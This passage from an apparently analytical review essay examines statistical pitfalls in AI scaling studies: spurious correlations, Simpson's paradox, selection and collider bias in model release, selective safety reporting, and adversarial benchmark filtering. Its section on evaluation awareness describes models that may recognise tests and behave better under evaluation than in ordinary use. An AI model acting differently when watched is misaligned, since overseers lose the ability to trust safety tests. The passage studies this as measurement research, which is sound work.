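Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes a broader claim. Amin collected scores for 63 base models from 16 families on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Across the eight models of the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989. Among large Llama, Falcon and OPT models, it was above +0.78. Amin concludes that reasoning and truthfulness compete below a critical size and reinforce each other above it, and puts the critical size at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia. (Despite the title, TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, not lying.)

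The correlation of −0.989 is less remarkable than it looks, because HellaSwag scores rise steadily with size, and any score that falls steadily with size will have a correlation close to −1 with them. Similarly, a child's height and number of milk teeth are strongly negatively correlated between the ages of six and twelve because both change with age. Amin's permutation test, which shuffles the scores at random, shows that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it cannot show that one ability interferes with the other.

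A simpler explanation is that the smallest models know too little to recognise a misconception, so they score near chance on TruthfulQA, and scores fall below chance as models grow and learn what people commonly write. This decline would be the first half of the curve that Wei and colleagues described. If so, the decline is real, but better reasoning has not taken away any truthfulness that the smaller models had.

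The Pythia results also don't clearly show a turn. The correlation of −0.989 covers all eight models, including the two above the supposed critical size, which have 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. A correlation that strong leaves only about 2% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores unexplained, so any recovery among the largest models must be slight. Amin's 95% interval for the critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and its upper end is above the size of the largest Pythia model.

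Of the other families Amin lists, OPT also has eight models, but BLOOM and Cerebras have six each, GPT-Neo has four and Falcon has three. With three models, a change from competition to cooperation means only that the middle one has the lowest TruthfulQA score, which would happen a third of the time if the scores differed by chance. Two other families, Phi and Qwen3, show no change of sign. Amin takes this to mean that their critical size is below their smallest model, but a rule that also counts families without a transition as consistent is hard to refute.

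Amin also divides both scores by the model's width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next, and finds that the Pythia correlation changes from −0.989 to +0.963. But as Amin acknowledges, dividing two scores by the same growing number can alone produce a positive correlation. Suppose four models score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on HellaSwag and 25, 23, 22 and 21 on TruthfulQA, a correlation of −0.98. If each model is twice as wide as the one before, dividing by relative width gives 30, 20, 12.5 and 7.5 for HellaSwag and 25, 11.5, 5.5 and 2.6 for TruthfulQA. The correlation is now +0.98, although no model has become more truthful. Amin also presents evidence that width matters from the internal activations of Pythia models, which does not depend on this division. However, it measures how similarly a model represents two sets of prompts, not how truthfully it answers.

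Part of Amin's result follows from how Amin sorts models into phases. For neighbouring sizes within a family, Amin divides the change in TruthfulQA by the change in HellaSwag. Models with a ratio below −0.1 go into a "tax" phase, and those with a ratio above +0.1 go into a "bonus" phase. Random scores would also produce one group with negative ratios and another with positive ones. To check that differences between families do not cause the positive correlation in the bonus phase, Amin subtracts each family's average, which raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.82. But this leaves only differences within families, and the sorting had already selected models whose two scores moved in the same direction within a family.

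A fairer test would fix a size boundary in advance and compare models on either side of it. The positive correlation among large Llama, Falcon and OPT models comes closer to this because it groups models by size, but it also pools several families. If one family had better training data, its models might score higher on both tests, creating a positive correlation even if the two scores were unrelated within each family.

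### Simpson's paradox

A trend that holds within every group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose three developers each release a family of three models. Within each family, the more capable models are less safe, but the later families are both more capable and safer overall.

| Family | Capability | Safety score | Slope per point of capability |
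|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 | 50, 45, 40 | −5 |
| B | 5, 6, 7 | 65, 60, 55 | −5 |
| C | 8, 9, 10 | 80, 75, 70 | −5 |
| All nine models | 2 to 10 | 40 to 80 | +4 |

Within each family the correlation is −1. Across all nine models it is +0.8, because the differences between families outweigh those within them. The pooled slope is a weighted average:

b_pooled = w × b_between + (1 − w) × b_within

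Here b_between, the slope through the family averages, is +5, and w, the share of the variance in capability that lies between families, is 0.9. That gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4.

The pooled slope therefore depends on how many sizes researchers test in each family and how far apart those sizes are in capability. If the models within each family were three points apart instead of one, w would fall to 0.5 and the pooled slope would fall to zero. If researchers tested only one model per family, w would be 1 and the data would not show the decline within families.

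A developer deciding whether to train a larger version of the same model needs the slope within families. The pooled slope is useful for judging whether the more capable of two models from different developers is likely to be the safer one, but it is misleading when taken as the effect of scaling up.

### A reversal that size does not explain

In *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), the correlation between scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, changes sign depending on which models are included, even though both benchmarks measure capability. The correlation was about +0.50 across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, but −0.64 across the 188 models for which more detailed results were available. This subset contains a disproportionate number of well-known models.

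In their introduction, Sha and Zhao call this a Simpson's paradox driven by model size. The explanation is plausible because larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, and a sample of similarly sized models would not show that shared improvement. If size were the whole explanation, adjusting for it should bring the two samples' correlations close together, but the gap shrinks only from about 1.14 to 0.95. The adjustment barely changes the correlation among the 188 models, from −0.635 to −0.625, and the adjusted correlation among the 3,502 leaderboard models of known size is +0.32.

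Splitting the models by size leads to the same conclusion. Within the subset, the correlation is −0.68 for models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. But when Sha and Zhao divided the full leaderboard into seven groups by family, size and openness, the correlation was positive in every group, so testing models of similar size is evidently not enough to make the correlation negative.

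Sha and Zhao acknowledge that selection or differences in training may also contribute. One possibility is collider bias. If some models become well known for mathematics and others for different strengths, a sample of well-known models could show a negative correlation between skills that are positively correlated across all models. The published results cannot confirm this, because they don't show why each of the 188 models had detailed scores.

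The reversal matters for safety trends because researchers often average benchmarks like these into a capability score. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks have correlation ρ, no weighted average of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ) / 2) with both. This limit is 0.42 at ρ = −0.64 and 0.87 at ρ = +0.50. In the subset, an average of MATH and MuSR would therefore be a poor measure of either skill, and a safety trend plotted against it would be hard to interpret.

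### Evaluation awareness and scale

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. If the ability grew predictably with model size, developers could forecast when safety tests would become unreliable.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen prompt of one kind a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They found that the distance from 0.5 grew with model size as a power law, across models from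 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

The sample gives little information about scaling within families, because only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to reveal a curve. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models from four families but name only ten when describing them: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one of GPT-OSS. (The count may include Qwen models that they left out of the main analysis.) The two smallest models are both Gemma and the largest is a Llama, so comparing the smallest with the largest also means comparing different families.

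Omitting Qwen is a more serious problem. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded the family because its results looked anomalous and other researchers had found signs that Qwen models had seen benchmark questions during training. They report in an appendix that evaluation awareness did not increase with size in Qwen. Removing a family that contradicts the trend is selection on the outcome unless there is an independent reason to distrust its results.

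Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for such a reason and found none. The earlier evidence of contamination came from mathematics benchmarks, so Manek checked the evaluation-awareness questions themselves. Given the first 60% of a question, Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than Gemma or Llama models did. The questions were also less predictable for Qwen models than similar ones from the same dataset, whereas memorisation would have made them more predictable. Manek notes that the checks cannot rule out more general exposure to text about AI testing.

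Manek then measured more sizes within each family, using a similar probe and the same 400 test questions.

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | AUROC, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.873, 0.694 |

A straight line through the Qwen results is almost flat, falling by 0.008 for each tenfold increase in size, while the line for Gemma 2 falls by 0.15. These results contradict a universal law, but they do not refute the trend in the families that Chaudhary and colleagues kept, because Manek tested none of those.

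The decline in Gemma 2 is uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of probe as Manek to some of the same questions. From the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, its AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.755 for base models and from 0.687 to 0.707 for instruction-tuned ones, which are further trained to follow users' requests. Manek's AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.660. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend when two similar measurements of the same family change in opposite directions.

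In the main part of their study, Nayan and colleagues measured test recognition from models' answers instead of with probes. They prompted 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, to classify whether each of 500 conversations came from a test. The 37 include Qwen3 models counted separately with reasoning on and off. Models with up to 2 billion parameters did little better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

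A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the AUROC, while instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. Switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode made no reliable difference. Nayan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning matters more than scale. That is true of a typical tenfold increase in size, but over the sample's full 64-fold range the same slope adds about 0.13, which is similar to the effect of instruction tuning.

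Still, the comparison shows how a mixed sample could exaggerate the effect of size. If most of the small models in a sample were base models and most of the large ones were instruction-tuned, the benefit of tuning would look like a benefit of scale. Chaudhary and colleagues avoided this problem by using only instruction-tuned models, but their sample still included unavoidable differences in how each developer tuned its models, which may matter just as much.

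Even the modest effect of size may come more from recognising a test's format than from recognising its purpose. Nayan and colleagues also used a set of 5,733 prompts in which both test and ordinary prompts could appear in either a benchmark format or a casual one. On this set, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The best score, 0.622, came from a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters.

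Across models, scores on the original conversations had a correlation of −0.18 with scores on these prompts and −0.11 with the probe results. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The size trend in one measure of evaluation awareness is therefore a poor predictor of the trend in another, and the power law that Chaudhary and colleagues found in probes cannot be used to forecast how often larger models will recognise a test and act on it.

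## How release and reporting select the models that can be studied

Researchers can pool only models that have been released, are still available, and give scorable answers. If a model's safety affects whether it meets any of these conditions, even a study of every available model can misjudge the scaling trend.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that survived an earlier elimination. In the standard example, from the Second World War, Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate a plane's weak points from the damage on planes that returned (*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a 1980 reprint of his wartime memoranda). Suppose enemy fire hits the engines of 100 planes, of which 60 crash, and the fuselages of another 100, of which 5 crash. Mechanics at the base will count 95 planes with damaged fuselages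 and 40 with damaged engines, although an engine hit is twelve times as likely to bring a plane down.

According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, most of the popular story about Wald has no documentary basis, because the only sources for this work are his memoranda and two short mentions in a colleague's memoir. In that story, the military wanted to put armour where returning planes had the most holes until Wald pointed out the mistake.

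Mutual funds that perform badly tend to close and drop out of databases, so the average return of the remaining funds overstates how funds performed overall. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, measured the same effect in shares. The 252 stocks in an Indian small-company index in September 2025 had returned 26.17% a year since 2016, compared with 21.23% for all 1,437 stocks that had ever belonged to the index. The gap is approximate because Ranse had to reconstruct past membership from trading data. A third of the stocks had left because they grew too large for the index, so the survivors excluded some of the best performers as well as the failures.

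### Selection on the outcome

Survivorship distorts a scaling trend when it affects small and large models differently. If small models tend to be less safe, only those that are unusually safe for their size will pass a safety threshold, while a typical large model can pass.

Suppose size and safety are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that developers release only models of above-average safety. Models one standard deviation below average in size have a mean safety score of −0.6, but only 23% are released, and those average 0.46. Models one standard deviation above average in size have a mean of 0.6, and the 77% that are released average 0.91. Selection therefore reduces the difference in safety between the two sizes from 1.2 to 0.45.

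Across all the released models, the standardised slope falls from 0.60 to about 0.28. The formula is

b' = r(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)

where k is the share of the variance in safety that selection removes. Keeping the upper half of a normal distribution removes a share of 2/π, or 0.637, so b' = 0.6 × 0.363 / (1 − 0.637 × 0.36) = 0.28. The correlation falls less, to 0.41. Keeping only the top 16%, those at least one standard deviation above average, makes k about 0.80 and lowers the slope to 0.17.

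Studying only the less safe half of the models would flatten the slope as much as studying only the safer half, because the normal distribution is symmetrical. In a large sample, neither selection rule can make the slope negative.

### Collider bias

The sign of the trend can change when developers select on capability and safety together. Suppose the two are unrelated and normally distributed across all trained models, and developers release a model only if the sum of its two scores is above average. The less capable a model is, the safer it must be to be released, so capability and safety have a correlation of about −0.47 among released models.

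This number comes from comparing the variance of the two scores' sum with the variance of their difference. Selection reduces the variance of the sum by a share k. It doesn't change the variance of the difference, because the sum and difference of two independent normal scores with equal spread are independent. The released models therefore vary more in the difference than in the sum, so their two scores are negatively correlated. The correlation is −k / (2 − k), which is −0.637 / 1.363 = −0.47 when developers release half their models and about −0.67 when they release only the top 16%.

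If capability and safety already have a correlation r among all models, the formula becomes

r' = (2r − k(1 + r)) / (2 − k(1 + r))

| Correlation among all models | Top half released | Top 16% released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

When developers release half their models, this rule reverses any positive correlation below 0.47. The more selective rule reverses even a correlation of 0.6.

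Release is a collider, meaning a variable that two others both influence. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) described the problem as it occurs in medical records. Catalog of Bias, a reference site on errors in health research, gives Berkson's example of gallbladder disease and diabetes. Either condition can put a person in hospital, so the two can be associated among hospital patients without being associated in the general population.

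*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the direction of an association depended on the sample. Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection, even after adjustment for age, weight, sex, diabetes and heart disease. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs appeared mildly protective. The researchers who analysed the app data calculated that non-random participation could explain the association.

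The analysis can also introduce collider bias. For example, if capability and safety each make a model more popular, adjusting for the number of downloads can create a negative association between the two in a sample that had none.

Griffith and colleagues explain that the association can be negative, zero or positive, depending on how capability and safety combine to affect release. Suppose the two are unrelated among all models, and developers release 10% of models that are weak and unsafe, 20% of those that are capable but unsafe, and 30% of those that are weak but safe. Capability doubles the chance of release and safety triples it, so if the effects multiply, developers will release 60% of models that are both capable and safe. Capability and safety then remain unrelated among released models. The association is negative if the actual figure is below 60% and positive if it is above.

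A release policy that requires more capable models to be safer would also produce a positive association between capability and safety. In the earlier example, if developers released a model only when its safety score exceeded its capability score, the correlation among released models would be +0.47. Researchers who know only that developers consider both capability and safety therefore cannot tell which way the trend is biased.

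### Private variants and retired models

The best-documented case of selection before release involves the Chatbot Arena ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate ranking for image tasks was included. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

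The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they used simulations to estimate the benefit of choosing the best one. Their paper gives inconsistent results. In a summary of the findings, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, as an earlier section reported, but in the main text, twenty variants raise it by about 50.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It says that it published its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any provider could use private testing. It also says that in 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, where several contributors to *The Leaderboard Illusion* work, which was more than it tested for OpenAI or xAI. In LMArena's simulation, choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes added about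 11 points, and this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. LMArena still planned to mark some scores as provisional until a model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

Much of the disagreement is about how much variants' scores differ. The best of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27. The best of 50 is 2.2 standard deviations above, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of only 5. LMArena simulated identical models, whose scores differ only because of chance in the voting. It objects in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the original simulation mixed this chance variation with real differences between variants, and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

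*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports two tests on the real ranking. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, a gap that LMArena correctly says is within the margin of error. Two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference between the variants.

Selecting a truly better variant can distort a scaling trend, even though it does not harm people choosing a chatbot. A developer that publishes the best of 27 variants gains about two standard deviations over one that publishes its only version. If developers of large models test more variants, this gain will look like an effect of size, and new votes will not remove the part that comes from real differences between variants. The effect on safety trends depends on how closely users' votes track safety among variants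 of the same model, which outsiders cannot measure without the private scores.

Results reported for a single model can also come from different variants. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If capability and safety scores come from different variants, the point on the scaling plot does not describe any real model.

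Models can also disappear from leaderboards after release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users without notice, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models made up 64% of the 205. Under its stated policy, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if enough cheaper or equally priced models scored better, so retirement depended partly on the scores Arena was measuring. LMArena has promised to mark retired models clearly.

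Researchers can't run a new safety test on a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it, but they can still test an old open model if they have a copy. A new test that covers models from several years is therefore likely to rely on open models for the early years and include closed ones only for the recent years.

### Which safety results developers publish

A study that relies on published scores also leaves out models whose developers did not report the relevant test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared seven leading models and found that almost all their developers reported results on common capability benchmarks, while most entries for safety and responsible-AI benchmarks were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these safety and responsible-AI benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that developers also test models internally but rarely publish the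 results in a comparable form.

Such audits can also miss results. The AI Index entry for Grok 4.1 on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, is blank, but Desai and colleagues list a result.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what eight developers had disclosed about one model each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI described tests for scheming or other misalignment, such as deception. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not mention any such tests. A trend in misalignment built from developers' reports would therefore describe mostly closed American models.

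Reporting can also become less detailed as models improve. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for how fully they described tests of bias, privacy, environmental cost and similar issues. A score of 1 means a vague mention without results. On bias, Meta's reports scored 3 for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 for Llama 3, 0 for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and 1 for Llama 4. Anyone using Meta's own reports to plot bias against training compute would have to stop at Llama 2.

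Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations averaged 2.62. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because developers scored 0 when they reported nothing, whereas outside studies were in the sample because they had evaluated something. The interviews in the same study give more direct evidence of selective reporting. One employee of a commercial developer said companies leave out environmental results to avoid looking bad, and another said the company played down bias because of the political climate. The interviews were few and anonymous, so they show that such motives exist but not how common they are.

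Tests by outside groups fill many of the gaps in developers' reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Only 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents. Selective reporting by developers should therefore matter less for safety studies that use independent results.

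Independent results are also selective. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that researchers have more reason to publish an attack that succeeds than one that fails, while developers have more reason to describe the defences they tested. If the scores for large closed models come from developers and those for small open models come from researchers who attack them, safety could appear to rise with model size even if it does not.

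Even results for the same test may not be comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) looked at three reports that included a test of practical virology knowledge. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the reports on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave no confidence intervals. In 2026, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some of Anthropic's main results came from internal testing systems or configurations unavailable to the public, and that such practices are common among leading developers. Outsiders who repeat a test may therefore be testing a different version of the model.

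*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no clear sign of strategic reporting when it compared estimates of models' capability from nine benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from ten that they do not. The difference was not statistically significant. This check covered capability, where almost everyone reports results, and the finding may not hold for safety results.

### Models that cannot follow the answer format

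Some models drop out of a study because software cannot read their answers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, a comma and a confidence score. One program accepted only replies in that format, and a more lenient one then tried to recover answers from the rest.

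Llama 3.2 1B followed the format strictly in 27.7% of replies and gave a usable confidence score in 71.6%. The other ten models all exceeded 96% on strict format and 99% on usable confidence. Shen kept the model in the study and included its answers without a readable confidence score when measuring accuracy, but not when measuring calibration.

The 80% rule that Karmakar and Chatterjee used would have excluded Llama 3.2 1B, while a 70% rule would have kept it. If researchers accepted only strictly formatted replies, the model would have failed under either rule. It was among the worst-calibrated models, but excluding it would change little here. On school science questions, the fall in calibration error per tenfold increase in size would shrink from 0.40 to 0.37. Excluding it would matter more within the Llama family, because only two sizes would remain.

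A format rule like this mostly removes small models, so part of its effect is range restriction. It could also select on the outcome. If better instruction tuning improves both format-following and calibration, the small models that pass will be better calibrated than small models in general, and the trend will look flatter than it is. Shen's results are not enough to test this, because only one model had serious trouble with the format.

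### How strongly safety would have to affect release

The size of any collider bias in real samples depends on how much safety counts when developers decide what to release. In the example above, only capability and safety determined the decision. Actual decisions also depend on cost, timing and competition, which reduces the bias. The table uses the earlier formula for indirect selection and again assumes that capability and safety are unrelated among all models and count equally in the release decision.

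| Share of the release decision due to other factors | Top half released | Top 16% released |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.47 | −0.67 |
| 50% | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 80% | −0.07 | −0.09 |

If other factors account for 80% of the variation in release decisions, the bias is too small to detect in most samples of a few dozen models. The bias is also small if safety has little influence of its own on release. For example, if the release decision correlates at 0.7 with capability but only 0.1 with safety, releasing the top half creates a correlation of about −0.05 between capability and safety among the released models.

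Collider bias could reverse a trend in safety only if developers weigh safety heavily when deciding which models to release, and outsiders lack the data to tell whether they do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena permanently publish the scores of every variant submitted, including private ones. If developers did the same for their internal safety and capability tests, researchers could compare released models with unreleased ones and measure the bias directly.

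## How filtering tasks and questions by performance creates trends

A scaling trend also depends on which questions the models answer. Benchmark designers often choose questions by how models perform on them, since a question that every model gets right cannot be used to compare them. The usual method is adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that one or more existing models answer wrongly. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also understates the ability of those models and so overstates how much their successors improve on them.

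### How a filter creates a calibration error

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, assigns 80% confidence to each answer and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated. A benchmark author then keeps only the 200 questions the model got wrong. Its accuracy on these is zero but its confidence is still 80%, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

A second model, no better than the first, also gets 80% of questions right and states 80% confidence, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly, so its calibration error is zero. Someone who compared the two models on this benchmark would wrongly conclude that the second developer had fixed the overconfidence seen in the first model.

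Real models make many of the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect. If both models have accuracy a, state confidence a on every question, and make errors with correlation ρ, the second model's accuracy on the kept questions is a(1 − ρ) and its calibration error is aρ. With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, both are 40%. The second model would still seem 40 points better calibrated than the first.

Shared errors distort measured calibration less when models can tell which questions are hard. Suppose two models are both 95% confident on half the questions and 65% confident on the other half, and are calibrated on each half. A filter that keeps only the questions the first model gets wrong will keep mostly hard ones. If the models' errors are independent within each half, the second model's accuracy and average confidence on the kept questions are both 69%. So the filter makes other models look overconfident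 only when they share mistakes with the first model that aren't reflected in their confidence.

### Regression to the mean

The first model would probably improve too if someone asked it the same questions again. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a question once and pass it the next time. A filter that keeps failed questions therefore selects some that the model failed by chance as well as some that are hard for it, and the model will tend to do better on the chance failures when retested. This is called regression to the mean, where cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be closer to the average when measured again. For example, the pupils who did worst in Monday's spelling test will, on average, do better on Tuesday without any teaching.

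For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy questions and a 30% chance on each of 500 hard ones. On one run, it misses about 50 easy and 350 hard questions. If it answers those 400 again, it will get about 150 right, so its accuracy on them rises from zero to 37.5% even though the model hasn't changed. Keeping only the questions it failed twice would still give an accuracy of about 31% on a third run, because nearly all of them are hard questions, and the model has a 30% chance of getting each one right.

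### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 public questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts in fields from mathematics to classics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how they filtered questions by model performance. Contributors first had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model answered it correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers chose from those.

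The table gives results on the text-only questions. Its calibration error is the root-mean-square kind, which is like expected calibration error but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 87 |
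| o1 | Yes | 7.8 | 84 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4 | 80 |

The models used to filter the questions had an average calibration error of 85.5, compared with 81 for the others. The difference is small, and Grok 2, which was not used for filtering, had the highest error of all. Filtering therefore seems to have put those models at little special disadvantage. Either the questions were too hard for any model of the time, or the models shared most of their mistakes. The filter models' accuracy did rise slightly from zero, as expected from regression to the mean. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness and lucky guesses, and warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

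When accuracy is close to zero, calibration error mostly measures stated confidence, so it falls as accuracy rises even if confidence stays the same. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the text-only questions. Their accuracy averaged 31%, compared with 6% for the eight models in the table, and their calibration error averaged 56 instead of 83. Accuracy was 25 points higher and calibration error 27 points lower, so average confidence had probably changed very little. This comparison is rough because a root-mean-square error is not an average gap. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar accuracy, at 40% and 39%, but their calibration errors were 56 and 40.

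The filter cannot explain most of the rise in accuracy, since newer models also do much better on other tests. But it gave the first models low scores, and nobody can tell from the published questions how much that adds to the apparent progress. Running old and new models on the submissions the filter rejected would show how large the effect is.

### Why filters collect wrong answer keys

A model that answers a question correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. An adversarial filter therefore keeps nearly all the questions with wrong keys and discards most of the others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the filter model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct keys and about 50 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. In general, if every question with a wrong key passes the filter,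 the share of such questions after filtering is their original share divided by the fraction of all questions kept.

Human review can remove some of these questions, but checking expert material is slow. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. After further audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

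Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation for an answer, so the researchers tested models separately on the text-only items where they had changed the question or answer. On this subset, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 74 to 45 and its accuracy rose from 19% to 49%. Across the seven models, accuracy rose by 34 points on average and calibration error fell by 34. The models were the same before and after, so a large part of their measured overconfidence on these items came from faults in the questions and answer keys.

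The gain may be somewhat overstated, because models helped make the corrections. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models attempt each question eight times, compared their answers with the answer key, and later used models to suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but a wrong key is easier to notice when models agree on another answer than when they are also wrong. The process therefore probably found a larger share of the errors that had lowered models' scores than of other errors.

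Wrong answer keys can also distort a scaling trend. On a question with a wrong key, a strong model that gives the true answer with 95% confidence is marked wrong, so the gap between its confidence and its score is 95 points. The gap is only 60 points for a weak model that guesses with 60% confidence and is also marked wrong. If a benchmark has many such questions, calibration can seem to stop improving or get worse as models become more capable. On the full set of questions, the corrections lowered Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error only from 56 to 49, since most questions had not changed.

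### Filtering against the largest model

Filtering questions by how the largest model in a comparison answers them can reverse the trend with model size. Suppose a large model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a small one answers 50. Both are right on 40, only the large model on 30, only the small model on 10, and neither on 20. If an author keeps only the 30 questions that the large model failed, the large model scores zero and the small one scores 33%, so the large model's 20-point lead becomes a 33-point deficit.

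This possibility matters for TruthfulQA, on which larger models were at first less truthful. Lin and colleagues wrote a first batch of questions, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. Larger models were also generally less truthful on these unfiltered questions, so the filter alone did not produce the trend.

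The second batch is not a perfect control, because the authors wrote it after learning what kinds of question GPT-3 got wrong. The GPT-Neo/J family provides better evidence, because it was not used in the filtering but showed the same decline. A filter based on GPT-3 could affect that family only through errors the two families share, and the benchmark is meant to measure shared misconceptions. The filter probably exaggerated the decline within GPT-3, but it is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

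### How the choice of filter changes rankings

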